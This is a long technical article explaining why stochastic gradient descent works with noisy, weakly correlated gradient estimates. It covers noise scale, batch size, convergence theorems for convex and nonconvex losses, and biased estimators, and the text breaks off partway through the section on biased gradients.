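# Learning with noisy gradients: why weakly correlated gradient estimates can still optimise an objective

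## What a noisy gradient is and how its quality is measured

Gradient descent is a method for finding settings that make a function's value low. A program starts from initial settings, works out the direction in which the function falls most steeply, moves a short distance that way, and repeats. Almost every modern machine-learning system, from image classifiers to large language models, learns by some version of this procedure. In these systems, the function measures how badly the system does its task, and the settings are the system's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its behaviour.

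Computing the steepest direction exactly would mean running the system over all of its data before every move, so in practice programs estimate it from a small random sample. These estimates are noisy, sometimes very noisy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that the estimates popular algorithms use to train simulated robots correlated poorly with the true direction, even while the robots kept improving.

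The agreement between a gradient estimate and the true gradient is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle is more than 90 degrees. An estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.1 lies about 84 degrees away from the true gradient. A walker who set off 84 degrees away from the direction straight down a hillside would be walking almost level. Training on such estimates still works, and much of the reason can be shown in a few lines of algebra once the terms are defined.

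### The terms

The objective is the function that training is meant to improve. When lower is better, it is usually called the loss. The algebra below assumes a loss; for a reward, the signs are reversed. The true gradient, g, is the vector of the objective's slopes at the current parameters, one per parameter, averaged over all the data. It points towards higher loss, so gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The survey *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in three steps: draw a random sample, compute a gradient estimate from it, and subtract a multiple of that estimate from the parameters. The multiplier is the learning rate, the sample is the batch, and the number of examples in the batch is the batch size, B.

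An estimate's error comes from bias and variance. The bias is the difference between g and the estimate's average over all the batches that could have been drawn. The variance is the mean squared distance between single estimates and that average. Averaging B independent examples divides the variance by B but does not change the bias.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) summarises the noise in one number, the noise scale N, which is the variance of a one-example estimate divided by the squared length of its mean. N is measured in examples. For an unbiased estimate from a batch of N examples, the typical error is as long as the gradient itself.

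Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes it in every direction. A bound L on the curvature means that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which rules out local minima above the global minimum where descent could get stuck. Neural-network losses are not convex, but the argument about a single step still applies because it needs only the bound L.

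The source of the data also matters. In supervised learning, the examples come from a fixed collection, so a bad step doesn't change where the next batch comes from. Each example has a right answer (for a language model, the next word of a text), and the loss averages the system's errors over the collection. In reinforcement learning, the system generates its own data by following a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and receiving rewards for its actions. The objective is the expected reward. Its gradient, called the policy gradient, has to be estimated from actions sampled from the policy, so a step that changes the policy also changes the data in the next batch.

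### What one noisy step achieves

Suppose the parameters move by the learning rate η times an estimate ĝ, against its direction. With curvature at most L, the loss changes by at most

−η (g · ĝ) + ½ L η² |ĝ|²

The dot product g · ĝ gives the gain predicted by the slope alone. The other term is the most that curvature could reduce this gain, since the slope may flatten out or turn upward along the way. This term grows with the square of the step length.

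Now average over all possible batches, for an unbiased estimate. The noise contributes nothing on average along g, so g · ĝ averages to |g|². It does make the vector longer: |ĝ|² averages to |g|² (1 + N/B). The expected change in the loss is therefore at most

−η |g|² + ½ L η² |g|² (1 + N/B)

This is a parabola in η, and its lowest point lies at η = 1 / (L (1 + N/B)). The guaranteed expected decrease at that learning rate is

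(|g|² / 2L) × 1 / (1 + N/B)

With no noise, N is zero and the decrease is |g|²/2L. If the learning rate is reduced by a factor of 1 + N/B, noise only divides the guaranteed progress by that same factor. If the learning rate stayed at its exact-gradient value with N/B at 99, the curvature penalty would be fifty times the gain. McCandlish and colleagues derive the same formula using the actual Hessian instead of the worst-case bound, which weights the noise in each direction by the curvature there. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats that derivation for current architectures and likewise measures the simpler N, because the Hessian takes a lot of computation.

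For an unbiased estimate in high dimension, 1 / (1 + N/B) is also very nearly the squared cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient g. With the best learning rate for each, a step along an estimate with cosine 0.1 therefore achieves about 1% of the improvement of a step along g. The cosine is squared because it affects both the length of the step and its direction. At cosine 0.1, the estimate is about ten times as long as g and its best learning rate is a hundred times smaller, so the step is about a tenth as long, and only a tenth of that length lies along g.

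Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, prove an exact version for a single vector, without averaging over batches. They study fluid-flow control, where a learned model supplies gradients in place of a simulator that needs more compute. If the angle between the model's gradient and the simulator's exact gradient is acute, some small enough step lowers the loss. The best decrease that the curvature bound L can certify is then the squared cosine of that angle times the corresponding decrease for the exact gradient. This ratio does not depend on L or the length of the estimate. With a cosine of 0.70, for example, the certified decrease is about 49% of the exact-gradient decrease.

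They add that this concerns one update at one point. An estimate can be excellent where it was measured but still be poor where the optimiser ends up. In their own experiments, the gradient from one learned model had a correlation of 0.996 with the simulator's, yet a controller that they optimised through that model, without their usual safeguards, left the objective 0.52% worse.

The squared-cosine rule also assumes that the step length can be chosen freely. Some optimisers take steps of a fixed length, however long the gradient estimate is. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress for these optimisers is proportional to the cosine itself, provided the steps are short enough for curvature to be negligible. A cosine of 0.1 then gives 10% of the progress of a step along the exact gradient.

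### A hundred bad steps or one better one

At cosine 0.1, it takes a hundred steps to match one exact step. If each step is one unit long, it moves 0.1 units in the right direction and 0.995 units sideways. The useful parts all line up, so a hundred of them add up to 10 units. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. Their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after a hundred steps it is also about 10 units, roughly equal to the movement in the right direction.

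One could instead average the same hundred batches and take a single step. The averaged estimate has a much higher cosine, 0.71. N/B falls from 99 to 0.99, so the step makes 1/1.99, or about half, of the exact step's progress. Taking a separate step on each batch makes about twice as much progress with the same data.

Averaging has diminishing returns because later examples partly re-measure a direction that earlier ones had already pinned down. The general pattern follows from the formula, with N held constant:

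| Cosine to the true gradient | Batch size, in multiples of the noise scale | Progress per step, against the exact gradient | Progress per example, against the smallest batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.71 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 81% | 19% |

The last two columns add up to 100% in every row, so using data efficiently means accepting gradient estimates that are weakly correlated with the true gradient. A cosine near 1 is a sign that a lot of extra data is being used to gain accuracy. This can still save time, because steps have to run one after another, while many processors can work on one large batch at the same time. McCandlish and colleagues model the trade-off over a whole training run. At the critical batch size, which their model puts at roughly the noise scale, training needs twice the minimum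 number of examples and twice the minimum number of steps.

In the hundred-for-one exchange, small batches have an advantage only far from the minimum. The exchange assumes that the gradient and the noise each stay roughly constant in size over all hundred steps, which is reasonable when a single exact step would remove only a small share of the remaining loss. In a perfectly round bowl, however, one exact step would reach the bottom. The gradient then shrinks as the noisy steps proceed, while the noise stays as large as before. Even with the best learning rate at each step, a hundred noisy steps remove about half of the excess loss, the same as the one averaged step.

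Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, suspect that language models spend their training in that far-off region. They trained language models with batches as small as a single sequence, and the results were as good as or better than those from large batches for the same computation. They advise against gradient accumulation, which sums the gradients from several small batches before each update, unless training runs on several devices that each hold a copy of the model.

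### Bias sets a ceiling

The algebra so far assumed an unbiased estimate. Wei and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of error. Let c be the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient. The expected cosine of an estimate from a batch of size B is then approximately

c / √(1 + N/B)

The derivation divides the average of the estimate's component along the true gradient by the estimate's typical length. The first quantity is c times the length of the mean estimate. The second includes noise and is √(1 + N/B) times the length of the mean estimate. This division is valid when the estimate's length hardly varies from batch to batch, and Wei and colleagues bound the error by the relative spread of the squared length. In their control tasks, the measured cosines followed the formula closely.

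As the batch grows, the square root approaches 1 and the cosine approaches c, which it cannot exceed. An estimator with c = 0.5 can therefore make at most a quarter of the exact step's progress, however large the batch. An unbiased estimator has c = 1, so its progress approaches that of the exact step.

With small batches, a biased estimator can have a higher expected cosine with the true gradient than a noisier unbiased one, even though bias limits the cosine it can reach. For example, if a biased estimator has c = 0.5 and a noise scale of 100, and an unbiased one has a noise scale of 10,000, then with batches of 10 the expected cosine is 0.15 for the biased estimator and 0.03 for the unbiased one. With batches of 10,000, it is 0.50 for the biased estimator and 0.71 for the unbiased one.

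Bias in this sense concerns only direction. An estimator whose average is exactly half the true gradient is biased by the textbook definition, but its c is 1 because the average points in the right direction, and doubling the learning rate fully corrects the scale.

A low measured cosine between gradient estimates and the true gradient is not evidence of bias. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) explains that when an unbiased estimator has high variance, each draw will probably correlate weakly with the true gradient, so the average cosine is small even though the average estimate equals the true gradient. The noise scale depends on the estimator as well as the problem. In the same paper, an estimator that differentiates through a simulation of the queues generally came much closer to the true gradient with one simulated trajectory than REINFORCE,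 the standard policy-gradient method, did with a thousand.

### Measuring without the true gradient

The true gradient is unknown, so the direct way to measure these quantities is to hold the parameters fixed and compute a very accurate estimate to use in its place. Ilyas and colleagues averaged over ten million observed state-action pairs, whereas standard implementations use about 2,000 per estimate. Wei and colleagues used about two million trajectories and computed the reference in two independent halves, which agreed at a cosine of 0.986 or better. From that agreement they calculated that the combined reference had a cosine of at least 0.996 with the true gradient.

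Comparing independent estimates with one another takes less compute than comparing them with the true gradient. Two estimates from separate batches have an expected cosine of about 1 / (1 + N/B). *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) uses this relation, for rescaled gradients, to judge how far sampling noise has weakened a measured alignment. For an unbiased estimator, the expected cosine between two estimates is the square of the cosine to the true gradient, so two estimates with a cosine of 0.01 to each other may each have a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient. The comparison doesn't detect bias, because estimates that share the same error can still agree with each other.

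Estimating the noise scale doesn't require a reference gradient either. The mean squared length of an unbiased estimate is |g|² plus the one-example variance divided by the batch size B, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations that can be solved for |g|² and the variance. When training runs on several processors, each already holds the gradient of its own small batch, and the update uses their average, so both lengths are available with almost no extra computation. Aach and colleagues recorded more than 400 training runs this way.

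### What counts as a small cosine

Whether a cosine as small as 0.01 indicates any correlation depends on the number of dimensions, which for a neural network is the number of parameters.

In d dimensions, the cosine between a random unit vector and a fixed direction typically has size 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If we choose axes so that the fixed direction is the first axis, the cosine is the vector's first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d, which gives a typical size of 1/√d.

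*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text representations with 384 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.051 in magnitude, which puts them about 3 degrees away from perpendicular. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents this near-perpendicularity as a basic fact about high-dimensional space, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes the folklore precise for large collections of random vectors.

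In a million dimensions the chance level for the cosine is 0.001, so a cosine of 0.01 is ten times that. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) shows that the deviation from a right angle, multiplied by √d, approaches a standard normal distribution as d grows. A cosine of 0.01 is therefore ten standard deviations above zero, and a random direction would reach it with a probability of roughly 1 in 10²³. An estimate with this cosine certainly contains signal, but so little that, by the squared-cosine rule, it takes ten thousand such steps to match one exact step.

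In high dimensions, the cosine between an estimate and the true gradient also varies little from one estimate to the next. If the noise spreads evenly over a million directions and the expected cosine is 0.1, single estimates land within about 0.001 of that value, so practically every step points downhill. With the same ratio of noise to signal in two dimensions, about 44% of the estimates would point uphill, and the steps would descend only on average. Real gradient noise does not spread evenly. If the estimates and the true gradient all lie close to a k-dimensional subspace, the chance level is 1/√k, so a cosine that looks large relative to the chance level for the full parameter count may be unremarkable.

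### What the argument assumes

The guarantee above assumes that the estimate is right on average, but many successful algorithms use estimates that are not. A weaker condition is often enough. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* assumes only that the average estimate has a sufficiently positive component along the true gradient, with limits on the average's length and the estimates' variance.

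It also assumes the same curvature, L, in every direction. In a real network, a few directions may be sharply curved and most of them nearly flat. Noise in a flat direction does almost no harm, while noise in a sharply curved one does the full harm that L implies, so two estimates with the same cosine can differ greatly in usefulness. McCandlish and colleagues call the equal-curvature assumption unrealistic, although in their experiments the simple noise scale and the curvature-weighted one typically differed only by a small constant factor.

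Finally, extending the bound from one step to a hundred assumes that the noise in one step doesn't affect later data. The single-step bound holds however the parameters reached their current values, even in reinforcement learning, as long as the estimate is unbiased for the current policy and the curvature bound holds. In supervised learning, an unlucky step loses a little progress, but the next batch is still just as informative about the mistake. In reinforcement learning, an agent that by bad luck has almost stopped trying a good action collects almost no further data about it, so it has little chance to find out that the action was good.

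## Convex problems: what the theorems guarantee

For convex losses, the argument about a single noisy step extends to a whole training run. A one-parameter example illustrates most of what the theorems prove.

Take the loss x²/2, which has slope x and its minimum at 0. Each reading of the slope carries fresh noise z with a standard deviation of 10, and step t uses the learning rate 1/t:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − (1/t)(xₜ₋₁ + zₜ)

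Multiplying both sides by t gives t·xₜ = (t − 1)·xₜ₋₁ − zₜ. So t·xₜ is minus the running total of the noise, and after T steps x is minus the average of the T noise values. The starting point has no effect on the result because the first step, with learning rate 1, cancels it. The typical error is 10/√T, which is 1 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000.

At x = 0.1 the slope is a hundredth the size of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a single reading has the right sign about 50.4% of the time. In one dimension the cosine similarity can only be 1 or −1, and here it averages 0.008. The error is still only 0.1, because the shrinking learning rate gives all 10,000 readings equal weight and their errors mostly cancel.

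### The Robbins–Monro conditions

This method dates back to *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which considers an experimenter who sets a level x, such as a dose, and observes a noisy response. The average response changes in one direction as x increases, but the experimenter doesn't know the curve. The goal is to find the level at which the average response equals a target. The procedure runs one experiment, moves the level by a small multiple of the gap between target and response, and repeats. SGD in one dimension is the case where the response is a slope and the target is zero. Robbins and Monro proved that the level converges to the solution in probability, meaning that the chance of being more than any fixed distance away goes to zero.

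The result depends on how the learning rates ηₜ shrink. Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2024), in *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation*, give the two conditions, for noise with zero mean and bounded variance:

- the sum of all the ηₜ is infinite;
- the sum of all the ηₜ² is finite.

An infinite sum of learning rates lets the parameters reach the minimum from any starting point. If the rates added up to 5 and the slope never exceeded 1, exact gradient descent could travel at most 5 units, so it could never reach a minimum 6 units away. Each step also adds noise with a variance proportional to ηₜ². If the squared rates have a finite sum, the noise still to come eventually becomes negligible and the parameters settle. The rate 1/t meets both conditions, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64. A constant rate fails the second condition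 because the sum of its squares is infinite. In 1954 Julius Blum proved convergence with probability 1 under these two conditions, as Weissmann (2026) recounts in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*.

The conditions guarantee convergence, but it can be very slow. If the curvature is 0.01 instead of 1, the rate 1/t shrinks the starting distance only in proportion to t^(−0.01), so halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁰. The rate 100/t would have been fine. The best schedule also depends on how good the starting guess is. In a special case of the Robbins–Monro scheme, Dvoretzky proved in the 1950s that the best learning rates have the form c/(t + c′). In the parabola example, a start known to be about 1 unit from the minimum calls for c′ = 100, which avoids losing that information on the first step.

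### The 1/√T rate for convex losses

In many dimensions, the standard proof tracks the squared distance to a minimiser x*. Let D be the distance at the start and G² a bound on the mean squared length of the gradient estimates, noise included. One step with learning rate η gives

|xₜ₊₁ − x*|² = |xₜ − x*|² − 2η ĝ · (xₜ − x*) + η² |ĝ|²

Now average over the random batch. An unbiased ĝ averages to g, so the middle term becomes −2η g · (xₜ − x*). A convex function lies above its tangents, so g · (xₜ − x*) is at least the excess loss f(xₜ) − f(x*). The expected squared distance therefore falls by at least 2η times the excess loss and rises by at most η²G². Adding this up over T steps, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving

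average excess loss ≤ D² / (2ηT) + ηG² / 2

Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of DG/√T. By convexity, the loss at the average of the points visited is no higher than the average of their losses, so the averaged point satisfies the same bound.

This proof doesn't use the cosine between ĝ and g. The direction of the noise matters through its component along the line from x* to xₜ, because the middle term contains only the noise's inner product with xₜ − x*. That inner product averages zero at every step because each step draws a fresh batch, so its contributions largely cancel over a run, like the sideways movements in the hundred-step example. In high dimensions, this component is also a tiny share of the noise.

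The rest of the noise is perpendicular to the path to the optimum. It affects the distance only through |ĝ|², which is multiplied by η², so a small learning rate suppresses it. Even so, at a cosine of 0.1, G is about ten times larger than without noise, and the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many steps, the same factor as for a single step.

Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove a version for smooth losses that average over a fixed set of convex examples. With changing learning rates below a curvature-dependent limit, the expected excess loss of the weighted average point is at most

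D² / Σηₜ + 2V · Σηₜ² / Σηₜ

Here V is the variance of the one-example gradients at the minimum. The same sums appear in the Robbins–Monro conditions, but here the sum of the squared rates only has to grow more slowly than the sum of the rates. A rate proportional to 1/√t meets this weaker requirement, even though the sum of its squares is infinite, and gives a bound of order log T/√T.

### Strong convexity and the 1/T rate

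The parabola example did better than 1/√T. Its error in x was 10/√T, and since the loss is half the square of x, the expected excess loss was 50/T. The reason is strong convexity, which means that the curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction. The pull towards the minimum then grows with distance, and g · (xₜ − x*) is at least μ|xₜ − x*|². Writing d for the expected squared distance, the same expansion becomes

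dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 2ημ) dₜ + η²G²

Each step now shrinks the existing error, including error caused by earlier noise. With η = 1/(μt), a short induction shows that after the first two steps the expected squared distance is at most G²/(μ²T). If the curvature is also at most L, the expected excess loss is at most L/2 times this bound, so it also falls as 1/T. Chen and Luss describe both this rate and the 1/√T rate as standard in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018).

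Noise also slows convergence most, relative to exact gradients, on strongly convex problems. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Demystifying SGD with Doubly Stochastic Gradients* that exact gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) to bring the squared distance to the minimiser below ε, whereas SGD needs a number proportional to 1/ε. Each tenfold reduction in the squared distance therefore adds a fixed number of steps with exact gradients but multiplies the total by ten with noisy ones.

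### Constant learning rates and averaging

In practice people often keep the learning rate constant for long stretches. The recursion for d shows what happens. The factor 1 − 2ημ shrinks the starting error geometrically, but each step adds a fixed amount of fresh noise, so the error levels off where the two balance. That level is proportional to the learning rate. In the parabola example, starting 100 units from the minimum:

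| Constant learning rate | Steps until the starting distance has shrunk from 100 units to about 0.1 | Typical error after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 690 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 0.22 |
| 0.0002 | 34,500 | 0.1 |

The 1/t schedule reaches an error of 0.1 in 10,000 steps. A common compromise is to start with a large constant rate, which approaches the optimum quickly, and cut it whenever progress stalls, which reduces the effect of the noise.

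Averaging is another way to lower it. Adding up all T updates at a constant rate and rearranging gives, for the parabola,

average of the points = −(average of the noise) + (first point − last point) / (ηT)

The noise term is again 10/√T. At a learning rate of 0.1, the individual points keep swinging by about 2.3 units, but after 10,000 steps the noise shifts their average by about 0.1. The starting point shifts the average by another 0.1, and leaving out the first few hundred points removes nearly all of this second shift. The method is called Polyak–Ruppert averaging, after Boris Polyak and David Ruppert.

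The calculation is exact only because a parabola's slope changes at a constant rate. On other losses, the points scatter unevenly around the minimum and their average can settle slightly off it, so the learning rate still has to fall. But it can fall more slowly than 1/t, so the schedule no longer has to match an unknown curvature, the requirement that led to the 10³⁰ steps above.

### How good is the last point?

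Most people who train models keep the last point rather than the average, but the best possible guarantees for the last point were established only recently. With learning rates proportional to 1/√t, its guarantee is log T/√T, which is worse than the average's by a factor of log T. In 2019 Prateek Jain and colleagues removed this factor with a schedule that depends on knowing the stopping time T in advance, and conjectured that no schedule could remove it without knowing T. Kornowski and Shamir (2026) proved the conjecture in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*. Even with exact gradients, the best rate for a fixed schedule that must work at every stopping time is √(log T / T).

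The proof relies on two conflicting requirements. Every late step must be small, because a run that happens to stop right after a large step can have an error as large as that step. The steps must also add up to enough distance to reach the minimum. Together these requirements force the learning rate to stay close to 1/√t most of the time, and the extra factor of √(log T) is then unavoidable for some high-dimensional convex function. This factor is modest, about 3.7 at a million steps. The corresponding question for strongly convex losses is still open.

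*Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for smooth convex losses, the last iterate of SGD converges at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The proof does not use the common assumption that the noise variance is bounded by the same constant everywhere, which is impossible to verify in practice.

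These are bounds on the expected error at a given time. *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (Ou, Paudice and Wang, 2026) studies how fast the error must fall along a single endless run, where the guaranteed rates are noticeably slower. For smooth convex losses whose gradient is zero at the minimum, the best guaranteed rate for the last point is about T^(−1/3) after T steps. It drops to about T^(−1/4) if the loss has kinks or if a constraint holds the minimum where the slope isn't zero. At these rates, making the error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many steps in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second, compared with about 100 times as many for a suitable average of the points.

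The gap comes from rare, very large noise values. Noise with finite variance can still produce them if they become rare enough, and an infinitely long run includes infinitely many. The expected error can be much smaller because any particular stopping time is unlikely to fall just after one. For somebody with a fixed training budget, the expected-error bounds are the relevant ones.

Adaptive learning rates can make the last point even worse. AdaGrad lowers its learning rate as the total size of its past gradient estimates grows. *Revisiting AdaGrad in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that AdaGrad's last point has no guaranteed convergence rate, even on a strongly convex quadratic. In the counterexample, the parameters sit at the minimum, so the learning rate stays high until a late pulse of noise moves them a fixed distance away. The average over the whole run barely changes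 because the excursion is short.

### Why no method does much better

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin showed in a 1983 book that 1/√T is the best rate any algorithm can achieve with the same noisy gradients for convex losses in general. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues developed information-theoretic lower bounds in 2012. The core of the argument can be shown in one dimension.

Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be a straight line with slope either +s or −s. The sign determines which end has the minimum. Wherever the algorithm measures, it gets the same slope plus noise, again with a standard deviation of 10. After T readings, the best estimate of the slope has an error of about 10/√T. If s is also 10/√T and the noise is normally distributed, even the best method gets the sign wrong about 16% of the time, and choosing the wrong end raises the loss by 2s. The expected excess loss is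 therefore of order 10/√T for any method, including those that use momentum or estimate curvature.

For a parabola with an unknown minimum, each slope reading is one noisy measurement of where the minimum is. Finding the minimum is the same problem as estimating a mean from T measurements, and with normal noise no method has a worst-case error below 10/√T. SGD with learning rate 1/t computes exactly the average of these measurements. Since the loss is quadratic in the error, the lower bound on the excess loss scales as 1/T.

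So on these problems SGD is limited by the information in the data, and weakly correlated gradients are not a defect of the algorithm. However, the lower bounds assume additive noise whose size stays the same as the gradient shrinks.

### Noise that shrinks with the gradient

If the noise in the parabola example is always ten times the slope, instead of fixed at 10, a single reading has the right sign about 54% of the time at any distance from the minimum. With a constant learning rate of 1/101, the expected squared distance shrinks by a factor of 100/101 at every step, or by a factor of about 10⁴³ after 10,000 steps. With fixed noise, the best schedule reduced it to 0.01 in the same number of steps.

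The 54% and the 50.4% are both close to 50%, but only the 54% holds all the way to the minimum, so in that case the learning rate never needs to fall.

Proportional noise arises when a model can fit every training example exactly, which is called interpolation. At parameters that do so, each example's loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the batch gradient is zero whichever examples are drawn. The variance V in Garrigos and Gower's bound is therefore zero. With a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent then converges at a rate of 1/T for smooth convex losses and geometrically for strongly convex ones, as exact gradient descent does. *Nesterov acceleration in benignly non-convex landscapes* (2024) describes this noise model as much closer to reality than the additive one for networks with more parameters than data points.

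Gupta, Siegel and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Nesterov acceleration despite very noisy gradients*, measured gradient noise in networks small enough to compute it exactly. They trained a network with four hidden layers to fit random labels on 1,000 random points. The variance of the gradient estimates was roughly a million times the squared gradient, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.001. The ratio stayed stable while both quantities fell by about ten orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for proportional noise when a network memorises a small dataset. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the next word of a text is often uncertain, so even a model that predicts it as well as possible has non-zero gradients on individual examples.

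Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method speeds up gradient descent by carrying part of each move over into the next. With exact gradients, it improves the convergence rate for smooth convex losses from 1/T to 1/T². The main result of Gupta and colleagues is that the method keeps the 1/T² rate under proportional noise only if the noise is smaller than the gradient. As the noise approaches the gradient in size, the learning rate that their proof allows shrinks to zero. In their simulations, the method diverged when the noise was large.

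They fix it by giving the carried-over move a separate, smaller learning rate. They call the resulting method AGNES and prove that it reaches the 1/T² rate however large the noise is relative to the gradient. When the noise is r times the gradient, both plain SGD and AGNES need about 1 + r² times as many steps as without noise. For strongly convex losses, the number of steps is also proportional to L/μ for SGD, which acceleration reduces to √(L/μ) for AGNES. If L/μ is 10,000 and the noise is ten times the gradient, SGD needs roughly a million steps and AGNES roughly ten thousand for the same reduction in error, ignoring constants.

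In simulations with noise up to 50 times the gradient, AGNES overtook SGD after an initial plateau, which grew longer with more noise. It also trained image classifiers better than either SGD with momentum or Nesterov's method, and the advantage appeared to grow as batches got smaller. The theorems do not cover those classifiers, because their training objectives are not convex.

### What survives without convexity

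Without convexity, the slope need not point towards the global minimum, and the distance argument fails. The single-step bound on the loss still holds. Summing it over T steps, for an unbiased estimate with variance at most V and η no larger than 1/L, gives

average of |g|² ≤ 2(f(x₀) − f*) / (ηT) + LηV

where f* is the lowest possible loss. A learning rate proportional to 1/√T makes the right side shrink as 1/√T. SGD therefore finds points where the gradient is small, but slowly: a gradient ten times shorter takes 10,000 times as many steps. Such a point could be a poor local minimum, or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

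To reach the global minimum, it is enough that a high loss always comes with a steep slope. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition makes this precise:

½ |g|² ≥ μ (f(x) − f*)

Every strongly convex function satisfies this condition, and so do some nonconvex functions, such as x² + 3 sin²x, whose graph has wiggles but no local minima besides the global one. Combined with the single-step bound, the condition implies that each step removes at least a fraction ημ of the expected excess loss and adds at most ½Lη²V. With a constant learning rate, the expected loss therefore falls quickly and then levels off at a height limited by the noise, as it does under strong convexity. Karandikar and Vidyasagar prove that SGD under this condition matches the best possible rate for convex functions with probability 1, not just on average.

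When the noise is proportional to the gradient and the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the best learning rate makes the loss converge geometrically to the global minimum. If the estimates have a typical cosine c with the gradient, each step reduces the expected excess loss by a fraction of about c²μ/L. With a cosine of 0.1 and L/μ = 100, that is one part in 10,000.

Deep networks do not satisfy the condition everywhere. If all the weights of a standard multi-layer network are zero, its output does not depend on its input. If the output bias also has its best value, the gradient is zero, although the loss may be far above its minimum. For such networks the condition can hold at most in the regions that training passes through, and the general guarantee is only that the gradient becomes small.

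## Estimates that are wrong on average: sign steps, clipping and random feedback

The guarantees for convex problems rely on noise averaging out over many steps, but bias does not average out. Suppose every slope reading in the parabola example is too high by 0.5, on top of noise with a standard deviation of 10. With the learning rate 1/t, x after T steps is −0.5 minus the average of the noise. The bias is hard to see at first because the typical error from noise is 10/√T, which takes 400 steps to fall to 0.5. After 10,000 steps the typical error from noise is only 0.1, and x stays near −0.5 however much more data is used.

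Many algorithms use biased gradient estimates. Some discard most of the gradient to reduce communication, some cap its length, and in reinforcement learning a critic's prediction errors can add bias. Whether these algorithms still reach the optimum depends mostly on how the bias changes as the true gradient shrinks.

### Relative and constant bias

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, write the estimate as the true gradient g plus a bias b plus noise that averages to zero. They assume that

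|b|² ≤ m|g|² + ζ²

with m below 1. The first part of the bound is relative and vanishes along with the gradient. The second part, ζ², is constant.

Take an estimate without noise, g + b, and a learning rate η of at most 1/L. The bound on a single step then simplifies, and the loss changes by at most

−(η/2) (|g|² − |b|²) ≤ −(η/2) ((1 − m)|g|² − ζ²)

So the loss falls whenever the bias is shorter than the gradient. If ζ is zero, this is true wherever the gradient is nonzero, and gradient descent converges as before, only more slowly. If ζ is positive, the guarantee holds only until |g|² falls to a floor of ζ²/(1 − m). A smaller learning rate can suppress the term added by noise, but neither a smaller learning rate nor a longer run lowers this floor. Ajalloeian and Stich construct an estimate that gets stuck exactly at the floor, so no better general guarantee is possible.

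Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the floor on the gradient becomes a floor of ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) on the excess loss. Without such a condition, a constant bias can make the excess loss grow without limit. One example is a convex loss shaped like a parabola near its minimum and like a straight line of slope 1 further out. If every slope measurement is too low by 2, the measured slope on the right-hand line is −1 instead of 1, and the parameter moves away from the minimum forever.

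A relative bias only slows optimisation. Without noise, it multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1 − m). Top-k compression, which keeps the k largest of the gradient's d entries and sets the rest to zero, has m of at most 1 − k/d, so keeping 1% of the entries can multiply the number of steps by 100. The squared-cosine rule gives the same factor, since the compressed gradient's squared cosine with the full one is at least k/d. This worst case occurs only when all entries are equally large. When Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier with 1% of the entries in each layer, top-k reached the same training error as uncompressed SGD, though more slowly. Keeping a random 1% slowed training much more.

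The error in a biased gradient estimate can also disappear as the sample grows. Chen and Luss study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where the exact gradient for one node may require data from most of the others. Sampling a few neighbours in each layer gives a biased estimate of this kind. Chen and Luss prove that, with high probability, SGD keeps its usual 1/T rate over T steps on strongly convex losses. The proof requires the relative error at every step to be at most proportional to 1/T, so longer runs need larger samples.

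### How far the direction may be off

A bias longer than the gradient is not necessarily harmful, because a smaller learning rate corrects an average that is merely too long. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, therefore put the condition on the inner product instead. Writing ḡ for the average estimate, the version without constant terms is

g · ḡ ≥ q|g|²

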